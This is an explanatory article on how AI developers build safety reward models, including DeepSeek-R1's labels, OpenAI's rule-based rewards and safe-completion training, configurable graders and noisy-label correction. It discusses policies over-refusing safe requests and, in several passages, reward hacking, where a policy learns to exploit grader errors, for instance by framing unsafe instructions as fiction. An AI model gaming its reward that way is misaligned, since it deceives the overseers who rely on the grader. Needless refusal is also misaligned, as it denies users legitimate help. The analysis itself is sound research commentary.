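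### Labelling one reply at a time

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained the safety reward model for its reasoning model R1 on single replies rather than comparisons. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company collected 106,000 prompts with model-written replies, each labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. It trained a separate helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of replies that another DeepSeek model had judged.

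Labelling each reply "safe" or "unsafe" on its own gives the scores a fixed zero point, which comparisons do not. With comparisons, the formula $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ gave only the gap between two scores. If $q$ is instead the share of labellers who would call a reply safe, the formula gives the reply's score itself. A score of zero then means, on every prompt, that labellers would split evenly between "safe" and "unsafe". A developer can therefore use the score to filter replies or to compare a policy's safety across topics.

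The zero disappears again during training, however, because the update depends only on how the replies to one prompt compare. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples 16 replies to each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a group has only four replies, all unsafe, with safety scores of 0.02, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.10 on a 0-to-1 scale. Their average is 0.05 and their standard deviation is 0.03, so the last reply gets a value of +1.67 and training makes it more likely. Four safe replies scoring 0.92, 0.94, 0.94 and 1.00 would get the same values.

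DeepSeek assigns each general prompt to either the safety set or the helpfulness set and scores replies to it with only that set's reward. On a safety prompt, a flat refusal and a refusal that explains the danger are both safe, so the safety labels do little to favor the more useful one.

DeepSeek used these reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. It rated the resulting model's own safety as moderate, about level with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Outside tests were less favourable. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe replies as OpenAI's o3-mini, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found some evidence that R1 was much less safe than DeepSeek's earlier V3 model. These results are weak evidence about the accuracy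 of the safety reward model, because the tests measure the whole model and the safety reward model was used for only 400 steps of its training.

### Breaking a policy into yes-or-no questions

Labellers working from guidelines still have to turn a long document into one judgement. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe how OpenAI split that judgement into small questions for a language model to answer:

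1. **The policy.** A written policy sorts requests and assigns each kind a type of reply. The example policy covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The model should comply, refuse briefly, or decline with empathy, as with someone who asks about methods of self-harm.
2. **The propositions.** The team broke the desired behaviour into statements that are either true or false of a reply, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" or "contains judgmental language". Rules then rank the combinations. For a request that calls for a brief refusal, a polite refusal beats a judgmental one, and both beat compliance.
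3. **The grader.** A language model reads the prompt and reply and answers yes or no to each proposition. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes a number between 0 and 1. Researchers labelled 518 replies by hand to tune the grader's instructions.
4. **The weights.** A model wrote four replies of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. A small linear model then learned how much weight each proposition needs for the total reward to put the replies in the right order.
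5. **The sum.** The weighted answers are added to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness, and PPO trains the policy on the total:

$$R_{\text{total}}=R_{\text{helpful}}+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the grader's probability for proposition $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The fitting procedure penalises any pair in which the better reply doesn't lead by at least 1 point. Suppose a user asks for a false police report, and the helpfulness model gives a finished report 3 points and a refusal 1. The grader puts the probability of disallowed content at 0.95 for the report and 0.05 for the refusal. If each unit of that probability subtracts $w$ points, the refusal leads by $-2+0.9w$, so $w$ must be at least about 3.3 to avoid the penalty.

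Mu and colleagues compared three policies of about GPT-4's size. One was trained only on helpfulness data, one was also trained on safety comparisons from experienced annotators, and one was trained with the rule-based reward. The first two columns show judgements by researchers on the team, who didn't know which policy had produced each reply. The last column uses Llama Guard 2, an outside classifier, on replies to 790 unsafe prompts from real chatbot conversations.

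| Training | No disallowed content | Answers safe requests | Safe according to Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 85.7% |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 98.8% |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 95.2% |

Training with the rule-based reward nearly eliminated the extra refusals, but the resulting policy was less safe than the one trained on human data. Llama Guard classified 4.8% of its replies as unsafe, against 1.2% for the human-data policy. The paper's main result is an F1 score that gives equal weight to avoiding disallowed content and answering safe requests. The rule-based policy scored 97.1 and the human-data policy 91.7, but even a policy trained with no safety data scored 95.8. A developer who considers one harmful answer worse than several needless refusals could reasonably prefer the human data.

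The first version of the human baseline refused every safe request in the evaluation set. Only a third of the annotated safe prompts included a refusal as a bad example, so the reward model saw three times as many good refusals as bad ones. These comparisons made up 1% of its training data. The team added refusals to the safe prompts as bad examples and retrained, and the table shows the corrected version. The rule-based reward avoids this problem because it penalises any needless refusal the policy writes.

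Policies trained with larger graders refused fewer safe requests. The largest grader answered 93.6% of the test propositions correctly, and the smallest 43.8%. Even an accurate grader might cause such refusals when disallowed content is rare, just as a toxicity filter can discard mostly harmless text. If 2% of replies contain disallowed content and the grader is right 94% of the time, about three quarters of its penalties fall on acceptable replies.

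A sum can also favor a harmful reply if its helpfulness score is high enough. The penalty has a maximum because the grader's probabilities can't go above 1, but the helpfulness score has no fixed range. If the policy learns to write a false report that earns 6 points for helpfulness instead of 3, the report's total is about 2.8 and the refusal's is about 0.8. The weights that ranked the original examples correctly would then rank the harmful report above the refusal.

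### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI used a different combination for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the problem with training a model either to comply or to refuse. They used two differently worded prompts to ask o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the same electrical details of igniting a firework compound from a distance. It gave full instructions when the question read like an engineering exercise and refused when the wording sounded more suspicious.

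The new method, safe-completion training, judges the reply instead of the user's apparent intent. One model scores its safety $s$ from 0 for a severe violation of the written policy to 1 for full compliance, with borderline cases in between. Another scores its helpfulness $h$ from 0 to 1. A reply can be helpful directly, by doing the task, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. The reward is the product:

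$$r=h\cdot s$$

These invented scores show how the product works for a request whose full answer would be dangerous:

| Reply | $h$ | $s$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full unsafe instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Full unsafe instructions, wrongly graded | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

With correct grades, the partial answer gets the highest reward by a wide margin. Unlike a sum, the product is zero for a severe violation, however helpful, and very low for a flat refusal. But if the safety grader wrongly gives the unsafe instructions 0.9, their reward is 0.81, which is higher than the partial answer's. Any safety score above 0.78 would also put them ahead.

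The harm from this mistake depends on whether the policy can learn which replies cause it. If the grader makes the mistake on a random 5% of unsafe replies, writing unsafe instructions gets an average reward of 0.04, and training discourages it. If the same 5% share a feature, such as being presented as fiction, the policy can learn to write only that kind and get 0.81 every time. A grader's overall error rate therefore isn't enough to judge whether it is good enough to train against. Yuan and colleagues don't report an error rate for their reward graders.

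The researchers compared two otherwise identical models, one given refusal training and the other safe-completion training. They also compared GPT-5's reasoning version with o3, though those models differ in many other respects. An automated grader scored responses to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In the controlled comparison, it rated the safe-completion model safer than the refusal-trained model on ambiguous requests and about equally safe on clearly benign or malicious ones. On malicious requests, it also rated the safe-completion model's safe replies more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale.

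Part of that last gain is expected because the scale gives a hard refusal 1 and general safety advice 2, and the training reward also favours safety advice over a hard refusal. In the human evaluation, reviewers rated replies to 2,000 prompts related to illicit behaviour. Their ratings are better evidence because they used their own judgement and didn't see OpenAI's policy.

| | Judged safe | Judged more helpful |
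|---|---|---|
| Controlled model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled model, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The gain in helpfulness is large, and the controlled model lost no safety. The remaining unsafe replies also tended to be less serious. On prompts about dangerous biology, an automated grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

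### Taking the rules as an input

A safety reward model normally learns one set of rules, and changing them requires retraining. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, trained one that takes the guideline as input along with the conversation, so a film producer and a language school could use the same model with different rules. It outputs a safe or unsafe label and a score between 0 and 1.

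The training data consist of real conversations paired with varied guidelines. In some examples, a language model writes a new category that the reply violates, so the correct verdict changes from safe to unsafe. In others, the reward model compares a strict and a lenient version of one category for the same reply, rather than two replies to one prompt, and learns which version is stricter.

On a test with unfamiliar guidelines, the model reached an F1 score of 94.6%, against 86.9% for the best existing model. But it follows the guidelines less closely than these scores suggest. In one test, it marked 84% of replies as unsafe when given the full guideline, and still marked about 72% as unsafe when the team deleted the category that each reply violated. A developer who removes a rule therefore can't assume that the model has stopped applying it. Only adding an explicit permission lowered the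 share substantially, to about 14%.

Jiang and colleagues then trained a small policy for each of five organisations' rules, with safety times helpfulness as the reward and either their own model or an ordinary Llama 3.1 model as the safety judge. The policies trained with their model averaged 4.80 for helpfulness and 0.81 for safety, compared with 3.61 and 0.90 for those trained with the Llama judge. Under every set of rules, the policy trained with their model had the better combined score but was less safe. They describe the Llama judge as overly conservative, and the much lower helpfulness of its policies supports that, but an organisation with strict legal duties might still choose it. They did not specifically study reward hacking.

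### Correcting noisy labels

All of these designs need some reliable labels, which are expensive. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of carefully checked labels to correct a large set of unreliable ones. It applies to single replies labelled good or bad.

It allows the error rate to differ from one reply to the next, since some replies are much harder to judge than others. For each reply, a small network estimates $\mu$, the chance that a truly safe reply was labelled unsafe, and $\nu$, the chance that a truly unsafe one was labelled safe. The network learns these rates by making the corrected labels match the clean ones on similar texts. The reward model then trains with an adjusted loss. For a reply labelled safe, it is

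$$\tilde\ell_{\text{safe}}=\frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_{\text{safe}}-\mu\,\ell_{\text{unsafe}}}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

where $\ell_{\text{safe}}$ and $\ell_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the ordinary losses under each label. The formula for a reply labelled unsafe swaps the two losses and the two error rates.

Suppose $\mu=0.1$ and $\nu=0.3$, and the reward model gives a reply an 82% chance of being safe. The ordinary loss is then 0.2 for a "safe" label and 1.7 for an "unsafe" label, and the adjusted losses are −0.05 and 2.45. If the reply is truly unsafe, the label is right 70% of the time, so the average adjusted loss is $0.7\times2.45+0.3\times(-0.05)=1.7$, the same as the ordinary loss with a correct label. The label errors cancel on average if the estimated rates are right.

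Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels clean and corrupted the rest. With their correction, the reward model's scores explained 80% of the variation in the clean test labels on a safety dataset, compared with 65% without it and 77% for the best competing method. They also used the reward models to train two policies, whose safety scores on HarmBench rose from 0.67 to 0.79 and from 0.52 to 0.70.

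Here "clean" only means that the team hadn't corrupted the label. If the original annotators shared a mistake, the method would treat it as correct and change other labels to match. Simulated errors may also be easier to undo than those of real annotators. Since the paper's main tests of the trained policies measure only safety, some of the gain could have come from policies refusing more often.

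### Where the disagreement moves

A written rule has an advantage over thousands of unexplained choices because people can read it and object. In the example policy that Mu and colleagues used at OpenAI, the ideal response to a request for criminal advice is a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. A year later, another OpenAI method, by Yuan and colleagues, gave that reply the lowest mark for helpfulness. Readers can compare the two documents and argue about which is right. By contrast, Anthropic's early assistant learned evasive replies from its crowdworkers' choices, and the researchers saw the problem only after training policies.

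Rules are also quicker to change than comparison data. A developer can rewrite a faulty proposition and test the grader on a few hundred labelled replies the same day, while a faulty instruction to annotators may mean collecting the comparisons again. Mu and colleagues found that some annotators favoured replies to self-harm requests that gave an American hotline number, which is no use to people elsewhere. Correcting that preference in a set of comparisons means finding and relabelling the affected pairs.

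But the policy model learns from the grader's interpretation of the rule, which can differ from the rule itself. OpenAI's revised policy forbids "meaningful facilitation" of wrongdoing, so a model may answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview but not usable instructions. The grader has to decide where an overview becomes usable instructions. The experiment with deleted categories shows how far a model's judgments can depart from the text it was given. The label "safety" therefore doesn't establish what a score measures, and the same is true of ArmoRM's named scores.

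Outsiders can also inspect less than the method would allow. Mu and colleagues published their propositions and grading instructions, but they state that the example policy doesn't reflect any real one. The reviewers who judged GPT-5's replies didn't see OpenAI's policy either, and they rated about 10% of the replies as unsafe or borderline unsafe. It's unclear from that figure alone whether the rule was too permissive or the grader had misapplied it. To find out, people would have to apply the written policy to the same replies. If they and the grader both passed a reply that the reviewers considered unsafe, the developer would need to change the rule. If only the grader passed it, the grader would have misapplied the rule.
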